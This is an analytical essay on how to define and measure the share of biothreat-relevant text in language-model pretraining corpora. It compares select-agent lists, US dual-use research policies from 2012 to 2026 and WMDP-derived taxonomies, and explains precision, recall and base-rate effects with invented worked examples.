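# Defining what counts as a biothreat-relevant document when measuring text corpora

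## What a prevalence figure counts

A language model acquires most of its knowledge from a pretraining corpus, a very large collection of text on which it learns to predict what comes next. Most of that text comes from the web. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented model, describes a starting pool of 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Filters for length, repetition and language cut the pool to 38.7 billion. Any corpus of this size contains text that bears on biological weapons, including papers on dangerous pathogens, histories of past attacks, policy reports, much ordinary virology, and possibly some pages that would help someone cause harm. The prevalence of biothreat-relevant text is the share of the corpus that meets some definition of relevance.

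Developers want to know this share mainly because they can act on it. Making a model forget what it has learned is difficult, so a developer may prefer to remove the documents before training. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic did this with text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They used a classifier to score every document for harmfulness and removed those above a chosen score. On hazard-related multiple-choice questions, where guessing would yield 25%, the model trained on the remaining text answered 30.8% correctly, compared with 33.7% for a model trained on unfiltered text.

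Prevalence helps developers estimate how much harmless text a filter removes. If one document in a thousand is relevant and a filter removes eighty in a thousand, at least seventy-nine of those eighty are harmless, and much of that text is probably biology that the developer would have liked to keep. Chen and colleagues found that an over-aggressive filter did most of its damage in chemistry and biology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on open-weight models in *Deep Ignorance*. EleutherAI, the non-profit laboratory behind the work, reports in an accompanying blog post, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, that removing roughly a tenth of the training data did little harm on most general benchmarks.

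A low prevalence figure does not necessarily mean low risk, because a few documents could contain most of the hazardous information. In *BioTIER*, a set of test questions for checking which biology queries a model refuses, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) say that only a "tiny fraction" of biomedical research relates to methods that could pose a catastrophic risk. They do not estimate the fraction, and they criticize the field for lacking a clear definition of hazardous information.

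### The five components

A prevalence figure rests on a definition, a corpus, a unit, an instrument that applies the definition, and an error rate for the instrument.

To be useful, the definition has to be a test that a person or program can apply to a document. The test can be crude. *CRC-Screen* (2026), a paper on screening orders for synthetic DNA, counts a protein as a toxin if the public database UniProt files it under a particular keyword. Everyone who applies that test gets the same answer, but that doesn't mean the keyword captures the hazard.

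For documents, researchers use four kinds of definition.

- Agent lists: a document counts if it mentions a select agent, a pathogen or toxin whose possession and transfer US law regulates through a published list. A program can apply the test by matching names, so a history of anthrax counts as readily as a laboratory paper.
- Research categories: a document counts if it describes dual-use research of concern (DURC), life-science research that someone could readily misapply to cause serious harm, or work on a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPP), a separate category in the US policy of 2024. The test turns on what the research did, and the name of a listed agent does not settle it.
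- Benchmark taxonomies: a document counts if it resembles the material behind WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice benchmark of biology knowledge whose makers chose it as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. The benchmark covers six topics, from dual-use virology to viral vector research, and comes with a collection of papers that serve as examples of text to remove.
- Uplift criteria: a document counts if it would increase a person's ability to cause harm compared with what they could do without it. A prompt in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), written to sort chatbot conversations, gives the flavour: one ground for a yes is "actionable guidance" towards a weapon, while medical, historical or policy material without such guidance gets a no.

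The denominator of a prevalence figure is the size of the corpus, which depends on when one counts. If every relevant document in the *Olmo 3* pool had survived the early filters, their prevalence would have risen about six and a half times because the filters removed other documents. Developers also change the mixture during training. O'Brien and colleagues trained first on web pages and then on annealing data, the smaller, higher-quality data used in the last phase of pretraining, where academic papers made up 23% of the text. A share measured in one mixture does not apply to the other.

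A prevalence figure usually counts documents, but sometimes it counts tokens, the words and word fragments into which a model divides text. *FLUX* (2026), a paper on cleaning web data, shows how much the choice can matter. One of its filters removed 9,027,536 documents for having too few words, which together held 0.11% of the tokens. Another removed 5,969 documents for having too many words, which held 0.42%. The short documents outnumbered the long ones by about 1,500 to 1, but the long ones contained nearly four times as much text. Biothreat-relevant material could make up a larger or smaller share of a corpus when measured in tokens instead of documents. Full scientific papers are long, but the academic entries in O'Brien and colleagues' annealing data averaged only about 370 tokens, compared with about 1,220 for the web pages in the same data.

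A document can also be the wrong size of unit to classify. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, label individual tokens because, they argue, a model can learn from a short passage on an otherwise irrelevant page. They cite GPT-2, an early language model that learned some French from stray phrases in English documents. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, examined only the titles and abstracts of biology papers, so they would miss a paper whose relevant detail appears only in its methods section.

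The instrument may be a human reader, a blocklist (a list of terms whose presence flags a document), a trained classifier or a large language model used as a judge. It directly gives only a flag rate, the share of documents it flags, including those it flags by mistake. Estimating prevalence from the flag rate requires knowing the instrument's errors. A false positive is a flagged document that does not meet the definition. For example, the filter used by O'Brien and colleagues removed a Wikipedia page about a college basketball tournament cut short by the Covid-19 pandemic. Precision is the share of flagged documents that meet the definition, and recall is the share of documents meeting the definition that the instrument flags. Researchers often combine the two in an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is high only when both are high.

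Measuring precision and recall requires a sample of documents with trustworthy labels, ideally from the corpus being measured. This sample is the component most likely to be missing. O'Brien and colleagues did not score their filters on the actual training data because labelling enough of it would have been too much work, and they think the false-positive rate was probably high. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that their pipeline lacks large-scale human validation.

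### Definition, threshold and instrument

One prevalence figure may be lower than another because of a narrower definition, a stricter threshold or a more accurate instrument. These causes are easy to confuse because any of them can reduce the number of flagged documents. A hypothetical corpus of 100,000 documents shows the difference.

Suppose experts read every document in a corpus of 100,000 and make no mistakes. They find 2,000 documents that discuss a regulated pathogen in technical detail, a prevalence of 2%. Under a narrower definition, which counts only documents that give practical help to an attacker, they find 50, or 0.05%. Each figure is correct for its definition.

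The flag rate can also change while the definition stays the same. Suppose a classifier replaces the readers and the broad definition still covers 2,000 documents. The classifier gives each document a score between 0 and 1 and flags those that score above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.3 it flags 4,000 documents, 1,800 of them correctly. At 0.8 it flags 1,000, 900 of them correctly. The flag rate falls from 4% to 1%, although the corpus contains the same relevant text. Raising the threshold increases precision from 45% to 90% but reduces recall from 90% to 45%.

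Finally, the measured prevalence can fall when the definition stays broad and only the instrument changes. A blocklist flags 6,000 documents, including 1,900 of the 2,000 that meet the definition. A better-trained classifier also catches 1,900 but flags only 2,000 documents in total. The drop from 6% to 2% comes entirely from fewer false positives.

| Invented case | Documents that meet the definition | Flagged | Flag rate | Precision | Recall |
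|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad definition, perfect readers | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Narrow definition, perfect readers | 50 | 50 | 0.05% | 100% | 100% |
| Broad definition, classifier at 0.3 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 4% | 45% | 90% |
| Broad definition, same classifier at 0.8 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 90% | 45% |
| Broad definition, blocklist | 2,000 | 6,000 | 6% | 32% | 95% |
| Broad definition, better classifier | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2% | 95% | 95% |

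A flag rate can equal the true prevalence by chance. If 2,000 documents in a corpus of 100,000 are relevant, an instrument that flagged 2,000 documents and got only half of them right would still have a flag rate of 2%, because its 1,000 false positives would equal in number the 1,000 relevant documents it missed.

Thresholds vary because developers set them to suit a purpose. Rathi and Radford, who used medical text as a harmless substitute for dangerous text, varied their classifiers' thresholds to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens. That range reflects their choice of thresholds, not uncertainty about how much medical text the corpus contains. Chen and colleagues also treat the threshold as a way to trade off safety against usefulness.

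A classifier's accuracy is harder to pin down than its threshold, since it may do well on one set of documents and badly on another. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they had a language model write harmful and harmless ones and compared their classifiers on those. A large model working from written rules had the highest F1 score, 0.96, compared with 0.94 for a small fine-tuned classifier. On the real corpus, they added the large model as a second check on the small one's flags, and the model trained on that corpus scored slightly higher on hazardous questions instead of lower. They suspect that real training documents differed too much from the synthetic ones.

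### Base rates

A classifier's precision will change when it moves to a new corpus, even if its error rates stay the same, because precision depends on the base rate, the proportion of relevant documents in the corpus. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of relevant documents and wrongly flags 1% of the others. On a test set of 200 relevant and 400 irrelevant documents, it flags 190 relevant documents and 4 irrelevant ones, for a precision of 98%. On a million documents of which 1,000 are relevant, it flags 950 correctly and 9,990 wrongly. Its precision falls to about 9%, and it flags 1.1% of the corpus, eleven times the true prevalence of 0.1%.

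Researchers often have good reason to test on an unrealistic mix. *CRC-Screen* uses 200 hazardous proteins and 400 benign ones, though hazards make up far less than 1% of what a system would screen in practice. A realistic sample of that size would have contained too few hazards for calibration. As a result, precision on the test set does not predict precision in practice.

A test by O'Brien and colleagues illustrates a related problem. Their blocklist caught 98% of relevant documents both in a test set of scientific papers and rewrites of those papers and in a larger set that added web pages, but its precision was 58% on the first set and 44% on the larger one. The blocklist had already flagged all the added web pages, so every irrelevant one counted as a false positive. Relevant documents still made up about 36% of the larger set, surely far more than in a general web crawl. Neither precision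 figure can therefore be used as the blocklist's precision on the training corpus, which an analyst would need to correct the flag rate for false positives.

### The published figures

Researchers and companies have published very few figures of this kind. O'Brien and colleagues list several developers who mention filtering their pretraining data for harmful content, and find that none gives precise details of how much they removed. OpenAI, for example, wrote in the model card for its open-weights model that it had filtered the data "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). In an interview in the same article, Stella Biderman of EleutherAI called the large companies "incredibly secretive" about pretraining and attributed this to competition and worries over copyright. Chen and colleagues disclose more than most. They report the threshold they chose, 0.939,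 but not the share of documents that scored above it.

Existing figures are hard to reconcile. O'Brien and colleagues ran two versions of their filter over the same 409,935,485 web documents. One version flagged 8.42% and the other 0.94%, a difference of roughly 31 million documents. Sharma and colleagues' first-stage filter flagged 4.5% of 52,713 papers from bioRxiv, a server where biologists post work before peer review. Taken at face value, the higher web figure and the bioRxiv figure would mean that biothreat-relevant text is nearly twice as common on the general web as among biology preprints.

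## Select-agent lists and dual-use research categories as tests for documents

Existing rules offer possible definitions of biothreat-relevant text. One is the select agent list. Another is the US government's written description, in place since 2012, of the dual-use experiments it considers most concerning, which identifies research that needs extra review or that the government will not fund. Neither was written to sort documents, and both give odd results when a program or a reader applies them to text.

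### The agent lists

Two US departments share the select agent list. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) covers agents and toxins that could pose a severe threat to public health and safety, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention rule *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024). The Department of Agriculture (USDA) covers threats to animals, plants and products made from them. Some "overlap" agents fall under both. By law, HHS must consider how badly an agent affects people, how contagious it is, and whether treatments or vaccines exist. These criteria describe the agent, not what people have written about it or whether that writing would help anyone misuse it.

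The select-agent list covers threats to farming as well as public health, so a count based on it includes text that few readers would connect with biological weapons. *Peronosclerospora philippinensis*, which attacks maize, was on the list until January 2025, so a paper on it counted as much as a paper on Ebola virus.

The Australia Group is an informal group of governments that coordinate their export controls to keep trade from supplying chemical or biological weapons programmes. Its members agree on common lists of pathogens and toxins that exporters need a licence to ship. Sharma and colleagues took search terms from the group's 2025 list and from US policy. As a basis for counting documents, the Australia Group list is much the same as the US one, since both govern the movement of physical material. Combining the two can only enlarge the set of matching documents, so a figure based on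 "controlled agents" means little unless its authors name the lists they used.

Officials revise the US list often. The law requires USDA to review and republish its part every two years, according to the department's final rule in the Federal Register (2024). HHS and USDA published parallel proposals early in 2024 and took public comments for 60 days, according to Federal Select Agent Program's *What's New* (2024). The final rules came out on 17 December 2024 and took effect on 16 January 2025. Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024) announced the removal of five agents: three species of *Brucella* (bacteria that infect livestock and people), African horse sickness virus and the maize pathogen. APHIS (2024), USDA's animal and plant health service, said that fewer regulatory barriers would help research on vaccines and diagnostics. In the HHS rule,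 CDC decided against adding hantaviruses.

Removing an agent from the select-agent list can lower the count of relevant documents overnight. Suppose 2,000 of a corpus's 100,000 documents name a select agent, and 240 of those name a *Brucella* species and no other listed agent. The prevalence falls from 2% on 15 January 2025 to 1.76% the next day, when the removal takes effect, although the documents are unchanged and just as useful to an attacker. The drop would probably be much larger in a collection of veterinary papers and hard to notice in a general web crawl. Adding an agent raises the count. If CDC had listed hantaviruses, every clinical report of a hantavirus infection would have been included. A study that compares documents from different years therefore needs to use the same version of the list for all of them.

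The regulations are also more exact than any match on names, because they exempt some strains and small amounts of some toxins. *Public Health Security*, a section of the National Institutes of Health grant rules, gives excluded strains as an example of work that does not involve select agents. A weakened strain may share its species name with a dangerous one, and a document that mentions a toxin seldom states how much of it anyone possessed. Many documents that name a select agent will therefore describe material that the regulations do not cover.

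Even a perfect match to the regulations would be a poor guide to hazardous text, because a sentence may name an organism that needs secure storage without containing any information that needs protecting. Botulinum neurotoxin is a select agent, but it is also a common treatment for muscle disorders and wrinkles. Foot-and-mouth disease virus appears in farming news, and smallpox appears in histories of vaccination. Sharma and colleagues expected their first-stage filter to catch such texts and relied on a later stage to discard them.

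The list also misses text that names no listed agent, such as a paper that describes a general method and demonstrates it on a harmless microbe. Sharma and colleagues note that AI models can now produce new protein designs and synthetic sequences that fall outside rules based on known agents. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, describe a similar gap in the screening of DNA orders, where companies have largely checked for similarity to known hazardous sequences. A new sequence can perform a hazardous function without closely resembling any known one. A search for names would work even less well, because a new design has no listed name.

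These errors in both directions are a good reason to use the list as a supplement. *BioTIER*, by Marshall and colleagues, does this by making select-agent status a secondary tag.

### From the Fink report to the policy of 2026

The dual-use categories are based on what an experiment does. They go back to *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, a 2004 report by a US National Academies committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink. The Fink report described seven "experiments of concern" without relying on a list of agents: those that would make a vaccine ineffective, make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs, increase its virulence, make it spread more easily, extend the range of hosts it infects, help it evade detection, or enable its use as a weapon. The committee wanted experts to discuss such work before anyone carried it out, or at least before anyone published it in full.

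The U.S. government added a list of agents when it turned the idea into policy. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) applied to 15 agents and toxins, all of them already select agents, and to seven categories of experiment. The categories were close to those of the Fink report, but they left out weaponization and added two others: making a host population more susceptible, and recreating an eradicated or extinct agent. Research in scope counted as dual use research of concern (DURC) only if experts could reasonably anticipate that its results "could be directly misapplied to pose a significant threat" with broad consequences.

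That last condition matters because much of biology is dual-use in a weaker sense. Patterson (2012), presenting the new policy for NIH, separated dual-use research (any legitimate research whose results someone could misuse) from the much smaller class of DURC.

ASPR, the preparedness office within HHS, explained in its FAQ that the government limited DURC review to a subset of agents and experiments because the review would be new to many institutions. That limit is sensible for a new set of duties, but an analyst who uses the resulting list of 15 agents to define hazard is relying on an administrative decision.

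In 2014 the government added a second policy, which made research institutions responsible for identifying DURC and kept the same agents and experiments. The first large change came in 2024, when the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* replaced both earlier policies and a separate 2017 framework on potential pandemic pathogens. It divided research into two categories. Category 1 continued the DURC approach, but with nine experimental outcomes and a much longer list of agents: every select agent, every pathogen in the highest risk group of the NIH guidelines, and most of those in the next-highest group. COGR, an association of research universities, said the policy "vastly expands" the agents and experiments that need review. Category 2 covered work that could produce or use a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPP).

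A footnote to the longer list exempts HIV and *Mycobacterium tuberculosis*, the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, even though both belong to the second-highest risk group. These are two of the most heavily studied pathogens in medicine, so an analyst who overlooked the footnote would count far more papers as naming a Category 1 agent.

On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on the safety and security of biological research. ASPR's *High Consequence Research Oversight* notes that the order required agencies to revise or replace the policy. The order also required them to suspend federal funding for research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which it defined as work that makes a disease-causing agent more harmful or easier to transmit. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent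 Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the activities the order listed resembled the DURC outcomes of earlier policies. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), who studied how biosafety staff understood the 2024 policy, describe it as introduced and "then quickly rescinded", although it was not formally replaced until the following summer.

That replacement is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. It replaces the 2024 policy and the oversight described in the policies of 2012, 2014 and 2017. It uses the seven outcomes from the 2012 policy, slightly reworded, to define dangerous gain-of-function research, which federal agencies may not fund. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, observes that most of the seven already appeared in the Fink report.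 The new policy drops the list of agents and applies to any microorganism, infectious material or biologically derived toxin capable of causing harm. Its drafters call this a shift from a list-based to a risk-based approach.

This policy is in force as of October 2026, but much of the detail is still to come. Funding agencies have until 17 November, 120 days from the date of issue, to publish guidance for research institutions. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps projects already flagged as potentially dangerous on hold until the agency has its own requirements in place. The select agent regulations are unchanged. No current federal research policy defines DURC or PEPP, so a new study that measures "DURC content" is applying a definition the government has withdrawn. The measurement may still be valid, but the study should specify which version of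 the definition it used.

Early experience suggests that removing the list changes which work people worry about. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the dispute over the new policy, reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold and that about half concern tuberculosis. The 2024 policy had exempted the tuberculosis bacterium from Category 1. The article quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a long-standing supporter of stricter oversight, who thinks the new policy could be either too loose or too strict. If specialists cannot predict how officials will apply the policy's wording to a grant proposal, a classifier trained on the same wording will not settle which documents are biothreat-relevant.

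### Agent, outcome and judgement

Each of these rules combines up to three conditions: one on the agent, one on what the experiment does to it, and one that requires an expert to judge the consequences.

| Rule | Agent | Outcome | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select agent regulations | On the federal list, with exemptions for some strains and amounts | None | None |
| DURC, 2012 and 2014 | One of 15 listed agents and toxins | At least one of seven | Results could be directly misapplied to pose a significant threat |
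| Category 1, 2024 | Select agents and many other high-risk pathogens | At least one of nine | Results could be misapplied with little or no modification |
| Category 2, 2024 | A pathogen with pandemic potential, or one the work could turn into such a pathogen | At least one of four | Work could yield or use a PEPP, or an extinct pandemic pathogen, that may pose a significant threat |
| Dangerous gain-of-function, 2026 | Any biological agent capable of harm | At least one of seven | Could result in significant negative societal consequences |

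The conditions in a row are joined by "and", so adding a condition can shrink the set but never enlarge it. If *A* is the set of documents that name a listed agent, *O* the set that describe one of the outcomes, and *J* the set that experts judge to be of concern, then *A* ∩ *O* ∩ *J* lies inside *A* ∩ *O*, which lies inside *A*. As an invented example, suppose again that 2,000 documents in a corpus of 100,000 name a listed agent. If 150 of them also describe one of the outcomes for that agent, and experts judge 20 of the 150 to be of concern, the prevalence falls from 2% to 0.15% to 0.02%.

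The 2012 policy required the same sequence of counts for research projects. Within 60 days, agencies had to report how many of their projects involved a listed agent, and how many involved both a listed agent and one of the seven effects. Within 90 days, they had to report how many were DURC. Reporting only the largest of these numbers would have given a very misleading picture of how much DURC an agency funded, and a study that counts agent names and calls the result dual-use content is misleading in the same way.

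Within a single condition, the alternatives are joined by "or", so a longer list of agents or outcomes can only enlarge the set. The 2024 policy lengthened both lists for Category 1, so its scope grew even though the structure of the test stayed the same.

Dropping the agent condition, as the 2026 policy does, also enlarges the set, other things being equal. In the invented corpus, 500 documents might describe one of the seven outcomes for any organism, and experts might judge 60 of those to be serious. That is 0.06% of the corpus, three times the 0.02% found with the list in place but still far below the 2% that name a listed agent. In a real corpus, the 2026 policy could produce a larger or smaller set than the older policies, because the final judgement has changed too. It used to depend on whether someone could misapply the results, and now depends on "significant negative societal consequences",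 which include the accidental spread of an agent as well as misuse.

Some PEPP research (Category 2) falls outside DURC (Category 1) because the starting organism need not be on any list. Under the 2024 policy, a pathogen qualifies as a PEPP if an experiment has enhanced it in a way that may make it a significant threat, "regardless of its progenitor agent". The policy excludes pathogens found in nature, however dangerous they are. A detailed paper on a naturally circulating pandemic virus would therefore not be about a PEPP, while a paper on a modest laboratory enhancement of the same virus might be.

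Under the 2024 policy, an outcome is "reasonably anticipated" if people with relevant expertise would expect it "with a non-trivial likelihood". They need not be confident that it will happen, but an outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely does not count. The 2026 policy uses almost the same words to explain what it means for research to "have the potential" for an outcome. Neither policy puts a number on that likelihood, so two experts could classify the same proposal differently because one regards a 5% chance as non-trivial and the other does not.

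Institutions have turned these conditions into yes-or-no forms. Virginia Tech's *Research Categories applicable to the U.S. Government Policy for Oversight* lists the agents and the outcomes separately. A researcher whose project matches both lists must notify the funding agency, which decides whether the work is Category 1. The researcher can do the matching alone, but the harder judgement goes to someone with more authority and, ideally, more information.

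### Applying a rule for proposals to finished texts

A reviewer of a proposal has to predict its results. An early NIH questionnaire, preserved in NIH's *Dual-Use Research*, includes a question about whether a product of the research "will" make a vaccine less effective. A finished paper reports what happened, so the question needs rewording. Suppose a team expected to make a virus more transmissible and failed. The proposal met the outcome condition of the 2012 policy, which covered research that "aims to produce" an effect as well as research that produces one. The policy does not settle whether the published account of the failure should count, so an analyst has to decide, and the decision will affect the total.

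Reviews and news articles create a larger problem because they don't present new experiments. On a strict reading, only documents that report qualifying research count. This excludes a review article that gathers techniques from dozens of such papers, although it may be more convenient for an attacker than any of the originals. On a loose reading, any document that discusses qualifying research counts, which includes the review but also every newspaper story about the same experiments. Wain-Hobson's essay on the 2026 policy would qualify, because it mentions the work that adapted bird flu and the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. The 2012 policy itself would also qualify, since it names all 15 agents and all seven effects in about a page.

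The loose reading can wrongly count a document that discusses no such research. A textbook chapter might name the plague bacterium in one paragraph and explain antibiotic resistance in another. It would meet both conditions without describing any work to make plague resistant. The drafters of the combined test intended the outcome to apply to the agent, and checking that requires a person or program to interpret the text.

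DURC is also a label for a project, not for each text the project produces. A press release, an abstract and a laboratory notebook can all concern the same research, but the notebook may be the only one with enough detail to repeat it. The 2012 policy allowed for this difference by letting agencies ask researchers to redact their publications when other measures could not reduce a project's risks. A definition based on the project would still count a redacted paper in full, even though it no longer contained the details that caused concern.

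Reviewers also have information that the text of a paper does not contain. Under the 2012 policy, agencies examined proposals and progress reports. Under the 2026 policy, an institution's review body must have at least five members with relevant expertise, who work with the lead researcher on a risk assessment. They are also supposed to weigh a project's contribution to medical countermeasures against its possible harms. A classifier given only an abstract has no comparable evidence. It also cannot easily apply the phrase "based on current understanding", which ties the DURC definition to what is known at the time of review. The assessment of a finding can change after it becomes textbook knowledge or someone discovers a harmful use for it.

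Some parts of the 2026 policy are unsuitable for classifying documents. The policy restricts research in certain foreign countries and by certain foreign institutions, so two identical experiments can have different legal status because of where they took place. It does not prohibit purely computational research, including the design of novel biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern takes part. These limits are understandable in a funding rule, but a document filter that copied them would sort papers partly by laboratory location and exclude computational designs that may be among the texts most worth finding.

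The new policy does touch on text, because its definition of significant negative consequences "could include an information hazard", meaning harm from spreading information. The drafters do not explain how a reviewer should assess one. If the agencies do so in their guidance, analysts may get an official test closer to what they need.

### What the official definitions offer

Despite these problems, there are good reasons to start from an official rule. Anyone can read the agent lists and policies, quote them and check whether a study followed them. An AI company's private definition may fit its purpose better, but outsiders cannot test it unless the company publishes it. Official lists also have some authority because HHS and USDA propose changes and take comments before they issue a final rule. These decisions are public and come with stated reasons, so a critic who thinks an agent does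 not belong on the list can respond to those reasons.

The agent list is also fairly stable. It changes by a few entries at a time, on known dates, and both the 2024 and 2026 policies left the select agent regulations in force. If one analyst cites the list as it stood on 16 January 2025, another can apply it to the same corpus years later and should get the same count, provided they agree on synonyms and spelling. The count may be a poor measure of hazard, but it is consistent, so it is useful for comparing two corpora or for checking that a filter has removed at least the obvious material.

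The dual-use categories are less stable and less reproducible. The scope of DURC changed substantially in 2024, and a different concept replaced DURC in 2026. The categories also leave more room for interpretation. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, score each of 1,000 papers three times on 17 criteria. They measured the agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers usually look for at least 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions and 0.67 before drawing tentative ones. None of the 17 criteria reached 0.80, and by the team's count eight reached 0.67. An open-weight model reached 0.80 on two criteria and 0.67 on only five, based on the individual values in the team's table, although the table's summary row gives ten instead of five. These figures measure only a model's agreement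 with itself. Two models, or a model and a biosafety committee, could easily differ more.

Their study also shows how a definition can change when researchers turn a policy into a scoring instrument. Sharma and colleagues describe their nine DURC criteria as aligned with the US framework, but the criteria differ from the nine outcomes in the 2024 policy. Their reliability table includes "novel platform" and "scaled production", which are not outcomes in the policy. The policy's outcomes include making a pathogen harder to detect and making a toxin more toxic, but no criterion is named after either. The paper also labels its fourth criterion inconsistently, as enhanced transmissibility in the reliability table and altered host range in the chart of scores. Readers therefore cannot tell from the scores how many of the scored papers meet the government's definition of DURC.

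## Hazard taxonomies built from the WMDP benchmark

Analysts can define relevance by example instead of interpreting policy wording. They gather papers on worrying subjects, then count the documents that resemble them. Several research groups have taken their examples from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, whose biology part is called WMDP-Bio. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published the benchmark's 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry in *The WMDP Benchmark* because existing tests of hazardous knowledge were private. They also wanted to help researchers develop unlearning, which alters a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge. Unlearning requires examples of text containing that knowledge, and other researchers have since used those examples to decide which documents are relevant to biological weapons.

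### How experts wrote and screened the questions

Academics and technical consultants wrote the WMDP questions from a threat model, an account of how an attack might happen and what the attacker would need. For biology, the threat model focuses on the knowledge needed to develop or acquire a biological weapon, including some of the tacit knowledge for troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Li and colleagues anticipated the objection that reagents and equipment are bigger obstacles for attackers than knowledge. They replied that laboratory automation and outsourcing may remove those obstacles, and that some kinds of knowledge help attackers get around them. They also argued that knowledge of more dangerous threats raises the expected harm even if the obstacles remain.

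WMDP-Bio has 1,273 questions on six topics. Dual-use virology and viral vector research have 228 questions each, enhanced potential pandemic pathogens have 233, and expanding access, which seems to mean the spread of biotechnology beyond established laboratories, has 135. The other 449 questions cover bioweapons and bioterrorism, which form one topic, and reverse genetics (making viruses from copies of their genetic material) and easy gene editing, which form another.

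Some of these topics are much closer to weapons than others. Viral vectors are modified viruses that carry genes into cells, and doctors use them in gene therapy. O'Brien and colleagues give a representative question on this topic, about which vectors work in both dividing and non-dividing cells. Anyone who works on gene therapy would need to know the answer. But the questions on enhanced pathogens cover much the same subjects as the PEPP category in the 2024 policy.

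Before releasing the benchmark, the team asked experts to flag questions they considered sensitive and dropped every flagged question. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts checked each question in those subjects. The team also took legal advice on whether publication would comply with US export controls. The first group of experts used their own risk models to decide what was sensitive, so the screening did not produce written criteria that others could apply to documents.

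The benchmark has also changed since its first release. The Center for AI Safety's announcement post, *The WMDP Benchmark*, gives a total of 4,157 questions. The biology part has since shrunk from 1,520 questions to 1,273, so two studies that both cite WMDP-Bio may have used different question sets.

### Counting the surroundings of the hazard

After screening, the remaining WMDP questions test proxy knowledge, which is close to hazardous knowledge but, in the experts' judgement, safe enough to publish. A question may cover a precursor to the hazardous knowledge, a neighbouring topic or a component of it. The experts deliberately left out the most hazardous knowledge, so a count of documents that resemble the benchmark's material will mostly include documents about proxy knowledge.

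A dangerous document might still be included, because it would probably share vocabulary with the harmless ones, but it would have almost no effect on the total. Suppose that 3,000 documents in a corpus of 100,000 resemble the WMDP-Bio material, and that 10 of them would really help an attacker. The prevalence under this definition is 3%. If the corpus had 100 such documents instead of 10, and the same amount of harmless material, the prevalence would rise only to 3.09%, even though the danger might be ten times as great.

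Li and colleagues have some evidence that a model's knowledge of topics related to a hazard indicates its knowledge of the hazard itself. They tested whether unlearning with WMDP material also removed knowledge from a private set of more sensitive biology questions. They report that it did, and conclude that the benchmark is a reasonable proxy.

The unlearning method introduced with WMDP also removed a lot of ordinary virology. Zephyr-7B's score on the virology questions in MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its college biology score fell only from 68.1% to 63.2%. A method that erases virology in general would lower scores on sensitive virology questions even if its examples were poorly chosen. The team used general Wikipedia text to represent what the model should keep, which may explain part of the damage. The number of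 proxy documents in a corpus may also be a poor guide to the number of hazardous ones, even if a model's proxy knowledge predicts its hazardous knowledge well.

### From questions to a collection of papers

Li and colleagues' unlearning method disrupts a model's internal processing of one collection of text, the forget corpus, while keeping its processing of another, the retain corpus, close to the original. For biology, the team assembled a forget corpus of 24,453 papers and a retain corpus of 66,360, all from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. The forget corpus includes the papers that the experts used to write the benchmark's questions. The retain corpus samples general biology papers. The team excluded everything in the forget corpus from it and used keywords to exclude other papers on the benchmark's topics.

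The published description does not list the keywords, name the categories of general biology, give the number of papers on each of the six topics or explain the size of the forget corpus. The corpus has about 19 papers for every question, so either the experts read many papers to write each question or a large part of the corpus never led to one. Anyone who registers and receives access can read the papers, but they cannot tell why a particular paper was included.

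The team disclosed more about its cybersecurity forget corpus. It published the terms it used to search GitHub and the full instructions it gave a language model for rating the results. The model scored each passage from 0 to 10 on whether it had enough technical detail for someone to carry out an attack, and the team kept only passages that scored 9 or higher. A textbook that discussed attacks in less detail was supposed to fail. This is a test of severity, although a language model applied it, and the team describes no such step for biology.

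A document therefore counts as biothreat-relevant under this definition if it resembles the forget papers in topic and style, regardless of how much it would help an attacker. Text about past weapons programmes is an example. Li and colleagues suggest that a model could lose its knowledge of these programmes without much effect on general biology or countermeasure development. That may be a good reason to remove such text, but it does not make the text useful to an attacker.

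A document's similarity to the forget corpus can also reflect scientific style rather than hazard. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models on the corpus for two passes, totaling 305 million tokens. This works out to about 6,200 tokens per paper, around five times the average for the web pages in their annealing data. An informal web page with practical instructions could easily look less like these papers than a harmless review of gene therapy does.

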